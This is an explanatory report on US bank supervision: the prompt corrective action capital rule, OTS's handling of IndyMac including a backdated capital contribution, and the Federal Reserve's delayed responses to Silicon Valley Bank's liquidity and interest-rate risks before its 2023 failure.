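Congress created OTS in 1989 in response to the savings and loan crisis, an earlier wave of thrift failures, and abolished it through the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. A year later, the OCC began supervising federal thrifts, the FDIC began supervising state-chartered thrifts, and the Federal Reserve began supervising the companies that own thrifts. OTS closed in October 2011. The act also gave the OTS director's seat on the FDIC board to the head of a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which does not supervise banks' safety and soundness. In 2010, the FDIC and the other agencies agreed on a new memorandum of understanding about back-up examinations.

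These changes ended a small agency's dependence on one thrift for up to 15 percent of its fee income. Fee funding continued, because the OCC also relies on fees from the banks it supervises. The changes also set no firm deadline for examiners at any agency to act on a repeated finding at a bank that was still profitable.

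## IndyMac, 2008: a rule that forces action and how it was avoided

US law forces supervisors to act on one kind of problem, a shortage of capital. Under the prompt corrective action rule (PCA) of 1991, a bank faces specific restrictions as its capital ratios fall, whatever its supervisor thinks of its prospects. IndyMac, a thrift in Pasadena, California, with about $31 billion in assets, reached the first of these restrictions in the spring of 2008. It avoided them for about seven weeks because an OTS official let it count $18 million of capital that had arrived too late.

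### The savings and loan crisis and the 1991 law

When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised thrifts before OTS, gave them time in the hope that weak ones would grow out of their losses. Between 1980 and 1982 it lowered its capital requirement from 5 percent of deposits to 3 percent, and it allowed accounting methods that made thrifts' capital look larger. But the delay gave owners with little of their own money left a strong reason to gamble with insured deposits.

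A total of 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loans closed or needed financial assistance from 1980 through 1994, at a cost of $197.6 billion, according to the *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve. *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the insurance funds' losses in the crisis at more than $125 billion. Both figures include more than the cost of forbearance, since many of these institutions would have failed under strict supervisors too.

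Congress asked for studies before it changed the law. GAO looked at 72 banks that had trouble meeting capital minimums in 1988. Supervisors had often known the causes but relied on persuasion, and they got better results when they used the strongest measure available. GAO proposed "tripwires", conditions that would oblige supervisors to act. The first would require action against unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy, because by the time capital fell it was often too late. The Treasury proposed a simpler system of zones based on capital alone.

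The supervisory agencies objected that tripwires would constrain their decisions, that nobody could quantify the quality of management, and that the right measure depended on each bank's circumstances. GAO replied that its plan would reduce discretion without eliminating it.

Congress adopted parts of both plans in 1991. Section 38 of the deposit insurance law, which contains the PCA rule, covers capital. Section 39 told the agencies to set standards for other matters, including loan underwriting, internal controls and earnings, and to take formal action against banks that fell short. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards on asset quality and earnings and let the agencies issue guidelines instead of regulations. They did so in 1995, which left them free to decide when to act on problems other than low capital.

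### How the rule works

Supervisors measure a bank's capital in several ways. Tier 1 capital is mostly the owners' money. Total capital also includes limited amounts of loan loss reserves and of debt that the bank repays only after repaying its depositors. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by average total assets. The two risk-based ratios divide Tier 1 capital and total capital by risk-weighted assets, a sum in which safer assets count for less. For example, a qualifying home loan counts at half its value and an ordinary business loan at full value.

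The table shows the thresholds in force in 2008, taken from GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), and the main restrictions.

| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No new or renewed brokered deposits without an FDIC waiver |
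| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | No brokered deposits or dividends; limits on growth; a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Also limits on officers' pay and, normally, on deposit interest rates; an order to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | Normally a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

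A bank must meet the minimum for all three ratios to stay in either of the top two categories. A bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalized if its leverage ratio is 3.5 percent. Most of the restrictions take effect by law, without a decision by the supervisor.

Brokered deposits matter here because a troubled bank can raise them quickly. Brokers collect savings from many customers and place them with banks, often those that pay the highest interest rates. A bank can use this money to grow without opening branches, but it cannot count on keeping it.

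Suppose Harbor Bank, the invented bank with a third of its loans in office buildings, has $1 billion in assets: $400 million of home loans, $300 million of office loans, $200 million of other business loans and $100 million of Treasury bonds. The home loans count at half their value, the other loans count in full and the Treasury bonds count as zero, so its risk-weighted assets are 200 + 300 + 200 + 0, or $700 million. With $57 million of Tier 1 capital and $15 million of Tier 2 capital (the reserves and debt), its total ratio is 72/700, or 10.3 percent.

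The bank then writes off $6 million of office loans. Capital and risk-weighted assets both fall by that amount, so the ratio becomes 66/694, or 9.5 percent. Harbor Bank still passes the other two tests, but it is now only adequately capitalized and needs the FDIC's permission to renew brokered deposits. If it writes off another $14 million, the ratio falls to 52/680, or 7.6 percent, and the bank is undercapitalized. Losses equal to 2 percent of its original assets would then have moved it from the top category to the third.

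The law also lets a supervisor treat a bank with an unsafe practice or condition as if it were one category lower, after giving the bank notice and a chance for a hearing. From January 2006 to March 2010, only the OCC used this power, and only twice.

### IndyMac's growth and OTS's response

IndyMac became a thrift in July 2000 with nearly $5 billion in assets. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) attributes IndyMac's failure mainly to its strategy of making or buying mortgages on a large scale and selling them to investors. Its yearly loan production grew from about $10 billion in 2000 to $90 billion in 2006. It specialized in Alt-A loans, which fall between prime and subprime and whose borrowers often supplied little proof of income. Nearly three-quarters of the loans it made from 2004 through 2006 had adjustable rates. In 2006 it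 earned 3 percent on such a loan, compared with 0.9 percent on a conventional one. Three-quarters of its option ARM borrowers made only the minimum payment that year, according to an IndyMac official.

For some loans, the bank did not verify income, assets or employment. The file for one $1.5 million loan held appraisals ranging from $639,000 to $1.5 million, with no explanation of why the bank had relied on the highest.

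IndyMac had only 33 branches and therefore few ordinary depositors. In 2006 about a third of its funding came from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored system that lends to mortgage lenders. After investors stopped buying its loans in August 2007, it turned to brokered deposits, which grew from about $1.5 billion to $6.9 billion by March 2008.

OTS examined IndyMac regularly, at times with as many as 40 examiners.

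| Examination began | Assets (billions) | Matters requiring board attention | Corrective actions | Composite rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | $5.7 | 2 | 19 | 2, then 3 |
| July 2002 | $7.1 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| September 2003 | $10.6 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| November 2004 | $15.0 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| November 2005 | $18.3 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| January 2007 | $26.5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| January 2008 | $31.3 | 10 | 24 | 3, then 5 |

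Examiners asked IndyMac for fewer corrections as it took on more risk, just as they had with Washington Mutual. In 2007 they scored it 2 on all six rating components. They also missed more at IndyMac than at Washington Mutual. OTS thought the thrift was sound, so it did not review loan underwriting every year. IndyMac's Conduit Division bought loans in bulk from other lenders and handled $31 billion of them in 2006. The bank's internal auditors reported problems in the division in 2005, and its outside auditor did so in 2006, but OTS did not examine the division until 2007, the year IndyMac closed it.

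Examiners also omitted some findings from their formal reports. In 2001 they discovered inflated appraisals and breaches of appraisal standards in lending to home builders. They told managers in person and in memoranda, but did not mention the problems in the official report for the directors. In 2007 they found appraisals by people who had never visited the property, and again OTS required no action. One examiner wrote in an email that rising house prices had been "a wonderful deodorant" for sloppy underwriting.

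The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that OTS should have taken enforcement action as early as 2005, when OTS itself warned in a report of falling capital ratios and concentrated risks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IndyMac’s shuffle ran over depositors*, OTS deputy director Timothy Ward said that officials became worried early in 2007 and moved up the next examination, but it did not start until January 2008.

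On January 17, 2008, OTS lowered IndyMac's composite rating to 3. OTS guidelines presumed formal action against a 3-rated thrift that was deteriorating rapidly, but the agency took none for five months. In April the examiner in charge pointed out that a formal action would be public and that the news might stop IndyMac from raising the capital it needed. A regional manager answered that publicity should not affect the decision. OTS still chose a confidential memorandum of understanding, which took effect on June 20.

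On June 26, Senator Charles Schumer published a letter questioning IndyMac's soundness, and depositors withdrew $1.55 billion. OTS lowered the rating to 5 on July 1 and presented a cease and desist order on July 3, but closed the bank on July 11 before the order took effect. The FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $10.7 billion, about a third of IndyMac's assets.

OTS officials blamed the letter for the run and for scaring off an investor. The run did determine when IndyMac failed. But the firm that OTS named as the investor said it had never been seriously interested and had based its decision on its own analysis. The FDIC had calculated in March that IndyMac needed between $2 billion and $3.5 billion to survive.

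### The backdated $18 million

A thrift's capital ratios at the end of each quarter determine its PCA category. In May 2008, IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections to the figures for March 31. Together with earlier corrections that IndyMac had not made, these corrections would have put its total risk-based capital ratio below 10 percent.

On May 9, IndyMac's chief executive held a conference call with the auditor and Darrel Dochow, the OTS regional director who had approved Washington Mutual's self-written resolution two months before. The chief executive asked whether the thrift could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by March 31. Dochow agreed without asking for documents. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac assigned $18 million of it to the first quarter, the amount it needed to remain well capitalized. The Treasury Office of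 Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) reconstructs these events from an Ernst & Young workpaper obtained through the FDIC's inspector general.

The audit reports only that the capital ratio would have been below 10 percent without the $18 million. IndyMac's quarterly filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission reported a ratio of 10.26 percent, but it also disclosed that credit rating agencies had downgraded many of its mortgage securities in April and that the ratio would have been 9.27 percent under the new ratings. OTS could have lowered IndyMac's capital category in May on that basis alone.

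Because IndyMac stayed well capitalized, it did not need an FDIC waiver to accept brokered deposits, which then equaled more than a fifth of its assets. The FDIC might well have refused a waiver, given its view of the bank's condition. Ernst & Young had also told IndyMac that it would not sign off on the quarterly review without the corrections. The firm accepted the backdating only because OTS had approved it.

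OTS later conceded that the money should not have counted, because IndyMac had no promissory note from its parent by March 31. An OTS spokesman, William Ruberry, played this down in International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*: "So, we're talking about a piece of paper in a file." The parent had about $18.3 million in cash at the end of March, so it could have made such a promise, but its board had intended the contribution for the second quarter. A capital threshold also means little if a bank can decide when its capital arrived after seeing its results.

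The backdating probably had a modest effect on the final loss. By May, IndyMac already held $11.2 billion of loans that did not meet the standards of government-sponsored buyers, and borrowers were at least 90 days behind on 12 percent of them. If the FDIC had refused a waiver, the bank might simply have failed some weeks earlier. OTS did more serious harm by taking the waiver decision away from the FDIC, whose fund would bear the loss.

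### Five more thrifts

At the inspector general's request, OTS searched for similar cases. It found 82 amended reports from fiscal 2008 in which a thrift had raised its stated capital, and five cases of backdating besides IndyMac. The Treasury Office of Inspector General judged the accounting improper in all of them, but OTS had handled them very differently:

- In August 2008, OTS's senior deputy director told regional staff to have a thrift backdate a contribution, although they warned that it lacked the necessary documents. The thrift already exceeded 10 percent, but OTS had demanded 15 percent in a memorandum of understanding the month before.
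- OTS told a second thrift not to backdate, and then let the entry stand when it did so anyway. The thrift's finance chief had said that it needed to stay well capitalized to keep its access to brokered deposits.
- OTS learned of a third case in December 2008, after the deadline for correcting the report.
- At a fourth thrift, which raised its ratio from 10.01 to 10.07 percent, a field manager overruled examiners who objected.
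- OTS made the fifth thrift reverse the entry and restate its accounts.

American Banker's *Watchdog Report Sharply Criticizes OTS for Backdating* cites unnamed sources who said one of the five was BankUnited of Florida. OTS closed BankUnited on May 21, 2009, the day the audit came out. The FDIC later estimated the cost of the failure at $4.9 billion, according to an inspector general's review quoted in beSpacific's *Treasury OIG*.

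Dochow went on administrative leave and then retired from federal service. The senior deputy director, Scott Polakoff, had become OTS's acting director by the time he went on leave in March 2009, as Wutkowski and Poirier reported in *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating by thrifts*. OTS issued new guidance on capital contributions in January 2009 and planned automatic checks for late increases in capital.

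### The rule's record after 2008

PCA largely ended one kind of forbearance, keeping banks open when they had almost no capital left. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 117 institutions became critically undercapitalized. The Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve found that supervisors closed 105 of them within 90 days and the other 12 within 129. Supervisors valued the deadline because everyone understood it. State agencies told to close a local bank could also cite it when pressed to wait.

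The rule did much less to rescue banks or limit losses. GAO counted 569 banks that fell below the capital minimums between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets, compared with 29.1 percent at the 25 banks that failed without first falling below the minimums. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, PCA was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

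These comparisons leave out banks that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds, so they may understate the rule's benefit. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for that reason. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, gave PCA some credit for the absence of bank failures between June 2004 and February 2007, though a strong economy would also have helped.

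The rule's main weakness is that it relies on capital, which falls when a bank recognizes a loss, and that may be long after it made the bad loan. At IndyMac, loss reserves shrank as a share of loans until 2007, although managers had discussed a possible fall in property prices since 2004. Washington Mutual was still well capitalized on the day it closed. Nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had been well above the top threshold a year earlier.

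Once capital did fall, it often fell too fast for the lower categories to serve any purpose. The inspectors general reviewed 108 failed banks that had dropped below the minimums. Only 22 passed through all three undercapitalized categories, while 20 went straight from adequate capital or better to critically undercapitalized. Examiners had lowered failed banks to a composite rating of 4 or 5 a median of 275 days before failure, but the same banks became undercapitalized a median of 107 days before failure. Supervisors therefore typically knew that a bank was in serious trouble more than five months before PCA required them to act.

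Reported capital was also unreliable. Half of the 5-rated banks under FDIC supervision had to make material corrections to their financial reports between 2008 and November 2010, usually because examiners told them to set aside more for losses. PCA therefore depends on honest accounting and on examiners who insist on it, but OTS allowed IndyMac to misstate its capital.

### Earlier triggers and the case for discretion

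In 2011, GAO again recommended that supervisors consider triggers that would take effect before capital fell. It tested candidates with a statistical model of bank failures. An average bank had about a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year. An increase of one standard deviation in overdue and other nonperforming loans raised that chance to 7.8 percent, and an increase of one standard deviation in the concentration of lending in a few sectors raised it to 3.7 percent. In the full model, using data from early 2008, banks that later failed without becoming undercapitalized had an average estimated risk of about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

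Those results show that the warning signs were measurable, but they also support the supervisors' case for discretion. If a model is accurate, four out of five banks that it gives a 20 percent risk of failing within a year will survive, and a mandatory measure would restrict those banks too. A temporary limit on growth harms a sound bank far less than a public order does, so a mild early trigger is easier to defend than a severe one.

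Discretion has other advantages. A fixed rule can scare off investors who might have rescued a bank, because they fear that supervisors will close it and wipe out their investment. It may also force many banks to stop lending at the same time in a recession. A threshold also encourages manipulation, as the backdating cases show. Using ratings as the trigger would create a similar problem. OTS officials already had reason to avoid a downgrade that would let the FDIC in, and they would have had more reason if the downgrade had also triggered mandatory restrictions.

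Supervisors had broad discretion under section 39 but seldom used it. The OCC required 21 institutions to submit compliance plans between 2006 and early 2010, and the other agencies rarely used the section at all. They preferred other enforcement tools, which they considered just as effective and more flexible. Most troubled banks came under formal action before their capital ran short, but usually after their finances had begun to decline. The evidence therefore favors at least some obligation to act earlier, even if supervisors still choose which measure to use.

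Of the 29 experts, industry representatives and officials GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change PCA. They preferred to take account of each bank's risk profile, raise the required ratios, or add a second trigger such as asset quality. The Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve asked the agencies to consider specific criteria for risks other than capital, higher minimum ratios, and insurance premiums that rose more steeply with risk. In fiscal 2012, the FDIC still listed that recommendation as awaiting final action.

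The agencies raised the Tier 1 threshold for the top category from 6 to 8 percent in 2015, but PCA's automatic restrictions still depend on capital. Silicon Valley Bank also counted as well capitalized before it failed in 2023. GAO's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Should Address Weaknesses in Their Process* (2024) recommended that both agencies improve how they escalate concerns.

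## Silicon Valley Bank, 2019 to March 2023: what supervisors found and what they demanded

Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company had about $212 billion in assets, failed on March 10, 2023, two days after it announced a loss on bonds. Examiners had recorded serious weaknesses 16 months earlier in how the bank prepared for withdrawals, and nine months earlier in how its directors and managers controlled risk. They told the bank to improve its models, plans and oversight, but none of the findings still open when it failed required it to hold more cash or fewer long-term bonds.

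The public record is unusually full. The Federal Reserve (2023) released more than two dozen documents with its April 2023 review, including letters that examiners had sent to the bank. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a second review, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), that September.

### A bank for start-ups

The bank began operations in 1983 and was based in Santa Clara, California. It served technology and life sciences companies and the venture capital firms that invest in them. In October 2022 it said that nearly half of the venture-backed companies in those fields in the United States were customers. A start-up typically deposits the money it raises from investors and then spends it on salaries and rent until it can raise more. The bank's deposits therefore rose and fell with the amount investors put into start-ups.

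Silicon Valley Bank's customers raised a lot of money from investors in 2020 and 2021. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Most of the new money was in accounts far above the $250,000 insurance limit, and at the end of 2022 about 94 percent of deposits were uninsured. Uninsured depositors had good reason to leave at the first bad news, and many of them shared investors, who could advise them all to leave at once.

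The bank did not have enough borrowers for all this money, so it bought bonds. Its securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, mostly US Treasury bonds and mortgage bonds issued by government agencies. These carried almost no risk of default, but many would not mature for years.

This left the bank with two risks. Liquidity risk was the danger that depositors would withdraw money faster than the bank could raise cash. Interest-rate risk was the danger that higher rates would reduce the value of its bonds and raise the cost of its deposits. Each could make the other worse, because heavy withdrawals might force the bank to sell bonds at a loss, and news of the loss might frighten the remaining depositors.

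### What higher rates did to the bonds

When market interest rates rise, older bonds that pay less become less attractive and their prices fall. A measure called duration, expressed in years, gives the approximate size of the fall. A bond with a duration of five years loses about 5 percent of its value if rates rise by one percentage point. For a whole portfolio:

loss ≈ value of the bonds × duration × rise in rates

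At the end of 2021, Silicon Valley Bank had $98 billion of bonds that it intended to hold to maturity. About 65 percent of them had more than five years left until maturity. Between March and December 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 0.25 to 4.5 percent. Long-term Treasury yields, which affect the price of such bonds more than the policy rate does, rose by roughly 2.5 percentage points over the year.

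The Federal Reserve OIG reports that the unrealized loss on these bonds, meaning the loss the bank would take if it sold them, grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion during 2022. The increase of $13.9 billion is about 14.2 percent of $98 billion. Dividing 14.2 by 2.5 gives an implied duration of about 5.7 years, so the calculation is:

$98 billion × 5.7 × 2.5 percent ≈ $14 billion

The bank's total unrealized loss of $15.2 billion equaled 98 percent of its $15.5 billion in equity at the end of 2022, before any tax benefit.

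Examiners could have made a similar estimate before rates rose. Assuming a duration of four to six years at the end of 2021, they would have found that a rise of three percentage points would cost the bank $12 billion to $18 billion. The estimate would have been rough, partly because the duration of mortgage bonds lengthens when rates rise and homeowners stop refinancing, but it would have shown that a large rise could wipe out most or all of the bank's equity.

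Deposits that pay no interest were one possible offset, because they become more valuable to a bank when rates rise and it would otherwise have to borrow at the new, higher rate. That gain lasts only as long as depositors stay and do not ask for interest. From the end of 2021 to September 30, 2022, the bank's non-interest-bearing deposits fell by a quarter, from $125.9 billion to $94.0 billion, according to a quarterly filing by its parent, SVB Financial Group (2022). Short-term borrowings grew from $71 million to $13.6 billion over the same period.

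### Why the loss stayed out of reported capital

Accounting rules let a bank classify a bond as "held to maturity" if it intends, and is able, to keep the bond until the borrower repays. The bank then reports the bond at roughly what it paid and discloses the market value separately. The reasoning is that a bank that holds a Treasury bond to maturity will get all its money back, whatever happens to the price before then. That reasoning fails if withdrawals force the bank to sell early.

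The bank reported its other bonds, classified as "available for sale," at market value. A fall in their price reduced the bank's reported equity but not the regulatory capital that supervisors measured. Under the rules before the 2019 tailoring changes, its regulatory capital would have been $1.9 billion lower in December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. The loss on the held-to-maturity bonds was about six times as large as the loss on the available-for-sale bonds, and the bank would not have had to deduct it under either set of rules. The bank's capital ratios therefore showed little sign of trouble, and the prompt corrective action rule, which depends on those ratios, did not apply.

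### A top score for liquidity, 2019 to mid-2021

The Federal Reserve sorts banks by size into portfolios, each with its own examiners and standards. Until 2021, Silicon Valley Bank belonged to the regional portfolio, for groups with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. The upper limit was $50 billion until July 2018, when the Federal Reserve raised it as part of tailoring. The change delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

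The San Francisco Reserve Bank examined Silicon Valley Bank jointly with the State of California. In their report of March 6, 2019, examiners wrote that Silicon Valley Bank's funding came mainly from private equity and venture capital firms, whose deposits moved in large and irregular amounts. They issued a matter requiring attention (MRA) on liquidity risk management, but in the same report they rated liquidity 1, the best grade, because the bank had ample sources of cash.

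In April 2020, examiners again noted large and volatile deposit movements. They kept the score at 1, counted a new $6 billion reserve of liquid assets in the bank's favor, and called its deposit base generally well diversified. In May 2021 they gave it another 1, noting that 51 percent of its assets were liquid. Examiners of regional banks relied on simple ratios, some of which treated large uninsured accounts as stable funding.

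Examiners also spent little time on the bank's liquidity. Under a Federal Reserve model for planning examinations, the recommended time for liquidity was 50 hours in both 2019 and 2020, compared with 3,920 and 2,880 hours for loans. Examiners spent more hours in total than recommended, but that total still fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while the bank's assets rose from almost $70 billion to more than $100 billion. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve classed Silicon Valley Bank as low risk and canceled five planned examinations.

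Examiners found serious problems in information technology. In February 2021 they issued three MRIAs and told the bank they were pursuing an enforcement action. They also considered lowering its management score from 2 to 3. After discussions with officials in Washington and California, they took neither step and decided to monitor the bank's progress. In May they reported that managers were "reactive as opposed to proactive" in identifying some risks, and left the score at 2.

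### A new team and six liquidity findings

Silicon Valley Bank's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, and it moved to the supervisory portfolio for large and foreign banks in February 2021. The new team did not take over until July because the old team was finishing its ratings. The San Francisco Reserve Bank had asked in March for 12 more staff, which would bring the team to 20, but it did not fill all the positions until August 2022. Between June 2021 and August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

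The new team examined liquidity first, beginning on August 16, 2021. On November 2 it sent the bank a letter with two MRIAs and four MRAs, just under six months after the old team had given the bank its last top score for liquidity.

Examiners found flaws in Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity stress test, which estimated how much cash would leave the bank in a crisis and compared it with what the bank could raise. The bank based the test on deposits at banks that were not comparable, did not distinguish enough between types of customers, and assumed that a crisis would develop gradually. Examiners also found that the bank counted on unrealistic amounts of money in its emergency funding plan and had not properly tested its funding sources.

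The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the April 2023 review, notes that these practices did not meet even the guidance that applied to banks of every size. The old team could therefore have cited them too. The bank's deposits had been concentrated and volatile since at least 2019.

In November 2021, the new team proposed a lower liquidity score and discussed a lower management score. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they needed more evidence, because the old team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Federal Reserve Board staff gave the team a waiver to issue the year's ratings six months late.

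### Governance findings and the first downgrade

To gather that evidence, examiners began a review of governance on March 14, 2022. On May 31 they issued three MRIAs, covering the board of directors, the risk-management program and internal audit. They wrote that the directors had not provided effective oversight and lacked experience with large banks. Executives' bonuses did not depend on how well they managed risk. That year, one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

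The bank had to respond within 90 days. It had already decided to replace its chief risk officer, who left in April, but it did not fill the position until December. Rules for banks of its size required a chief risk officer, so supervisors could have cited a violation. After consulting Board staff, they chose not to, because the bank was looking for a replacement.

Supervisors presented new ratings to the directors on July 21 and issued them on August 17, 2022. They lowered the CAMELS composite and the management score from 2 to 3, and the liquidity score from 1 to 2. These were the first downgrades since at least 2017. A liquidity score of 2 still meant "satisfactory," and the score for sensitivity to market risk, which includes interest rate risk, stayed at 2.

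Supervisors rated the parent company separately on a four-grade scale and gave its governance a "Deficient-1," the second-worst grade. The worst, "Deficient-2," would have meant that the company's failings threatened its safety and soundness, and supervisors agreed that they did not. In September, the Federal Reserve notified the group that it was not "well managed," which barred it from certain acquisitions and new financial activities but still let the bank keep its bonds and rely on the same depositors.

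### Failed stress tests

On July 1, 2022, Silicon Valley Bank became subject to a rule that required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, as measured by its own test. By then the bank had built a better test in response to the 2021 findings, and it repeatedly failed it. The shortfall was about $18 billion over 30 days as of August 31, and about $23 billion over 90 days as of September 30.

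Managers and supervisors called the 30-day gap "operational," because the bank lacked the arrangements to turn its assets into cash quickly. In the ratings letter of August 17, supervisors wrote that the bank's liquidity reflected "a sufficient buffer." The Federal Reserve later concluded that the bank had apparently broken the rule, and that an MRIA ordering it to raise more liquidity at once would have been appropriate.

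In October, managers changed two of the test's assumptions. One change cut the estimated need for cash over 30 days by about $8 billion, and the other cut it by about $5 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to assess them in a review of several large banks that started in January 2023. Early in that review, staff concluded that the test was still inadequate and that they would recommend an MRIA. They also calculated that faster withdrawals could add as much as $27 billion to the outflow in the first 30 days. The bank failed before they finalized their conclusions.

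### Interest-rate risk comes last

The bank measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. One measure estimated how a change in rates would affect net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid) over the next year. The other estimated the effect on the economic value of equity, the present value of the bank's assets minus the present value of its liabilities, and captured the long-term danger from its bonds. The bank had exceeded its own limits on the second measure on and off since 2017, but the directors' overall statement of acceptable risk covered only net interest income.

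Examiners noticed these breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. They responded to weaknesses in interest-rate risk management with advice or spoken observations and did not issue a finding. One examiner typically had two or three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and investments, and sometimes liquidity as well.

In January 2022, the bank told supervisors it was considering assuming that deposits would stay longer, and it made the change in April. Long-lasting, low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, so the new assumption offset part of the expected loss on bonds in the model without changing the bank's actual position. Also in April, the bank showed supervisors a list of gaps in its interest-rate controls, including poor data and too few scenarios. Supervisors recorded no concerns and did not change their plans for the year.

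From March to July 2022, the bank also removed its hedges, contracts that would have protected its income if rates rose. It expected rates to fall, and selling the contracts brought in profits.

In June 2022, a separate surveillance team at the Federal Reserve Board named SVB Financial Group among the firms with the highest unrealized bond losses and warned that such firms might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors left. It also put the group on a watch list of firms likely to be downgraded. The examiners considered a full review of interest-rate risk in 2022, but put it off until 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first.

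On October 11, 2022, the Federal Reserve gave the group the highest rating for capital. According to a later briefing, its total unrealized losses at the end of September equaled 110 percent of its capital. For the capital rating, examiners had studied how the group audited its capital planning and how it projected loan losses under stress, work that would not have revealed the loss on its bonds.

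On the same day, examiners proposed keeping the score for sensitivity to market risk at 2. The bank then told them that its net interest income would fall, although its model had predicted that higher rates would raise it. At a second meeting on November 1, examiners agreed to lower the score to 3. On November 15 they issued an MRA on the model, the only interest-rate finding still open when the bank failed. They did not tell the bank about the lower score because they planned to send all its new ratings together in early 2023.

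The November 2022 finding came too late to prevent most of the loss. Supervisors could have limited the damage by ordering the bank to buy shorter bonds in 2021 or to keep its hedges in early 2022. At the end of 2022, they could still have pressed the bank to raise capital before depositors became alarmed.

### The undelivered memorandum

A "Deficient-1" rating normally leads to an informal action, and in August 2022 supervisors told the bank that they planned a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed on March 10, 2023, more than seven months after supervisors had presented the ratings to the directors. The San Francisco Reserve Bank, the Board's supervision staff, the Board's lawyers and the State of California all had to take part in the drafting, which slowed further while they considered whether to include the results of upcoming examinations.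 The governance examination had begun 361 days before the failure, about twice the OCC's 180-day target for proposing an action to a bank it supervises.

The Federal Reserve says the draft covered oversight by the directors and senior managers, the risk-management program, information technology, liquidity risk management, outside vendors and internal audit, but does not list interest-rate risk.

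Meanwhile, supervisors kept issuing warnings. In a December 1, 2022 memorandum, the examination team told senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession, and that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, including money the bank managed for them outside its own accounts. In January 2023, officials confirmed the planned downgrade for interest-rate sensitivity. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, they left open whether the liquidity score would go up or down, depending on deposit outflows. On February 14, staff briefed the Board of Governors and used the bank as an example of a large firm facing significant risks to its safety.

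The table shows how long supervisors took to move from each recognition to the next step.

| What supervisors had recognized | Next step | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, volatile deposits (March 6, 2019) | Six liquidity findings (November 2, 2021) | 2 years 8 months |
| Inadequate liquidity management (November 2, 2021) | Liquidity score lowered from 1 to 2 (August 17, 2022) | 9½ months |
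| Possible grounds for a lower management score (November 2021) | Management score and composite lowered to 3 (August 17, 2022) | 9 months |
| Breaches of the long-term interest-rate limit (2020 examination) | MRA on the interest-rate model (November 15, 2022) | About 2 years |
| Large unrealized losses (surveillance report, June 2022) | The same MRA | 5 months |
| Need for a memorandum (August 17, 2022) | None before the failure | Nearly 7 months |
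| Need for a lower sensitivity score (November 1, 2022) | None before the failure | 18 weeks |

The new team found problems fairly quickly, reaching findings 11 weeks after the start of each of its first two major examinations. It took much longer to change a rating or start an enforcement action.

### Fifty-four findings, of which 31 were open

The Federal Reserve issued 54 MRAs and MRIAs to the bank and its parent from 2019 onward. When the bank failed, 31 were still open, which implies that supervisors had closed 23. Accounts of the case cite both totals. The 31 open findings were about three times the average for similar banks, and they exclude four open findings on consumer protection.

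Sorted by subject, the open findings were:

| Subject | Open findings | Of which MRIAs | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside vendors | 15 | 7 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Directors, risk-management program and internal audit | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and estimates of loan losses | 3 | 0 | August 2021 |
| Money laundering controls and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |
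| Interest-rate risk | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Total | 31 | 12 | |

Nearly half of the open findings concerned technology, data and vendors, which had little to do with the failure. The bank received one finding on interest-rate risk, at the lower of the two grades, and seven higher-grade findings on technology and vendors.

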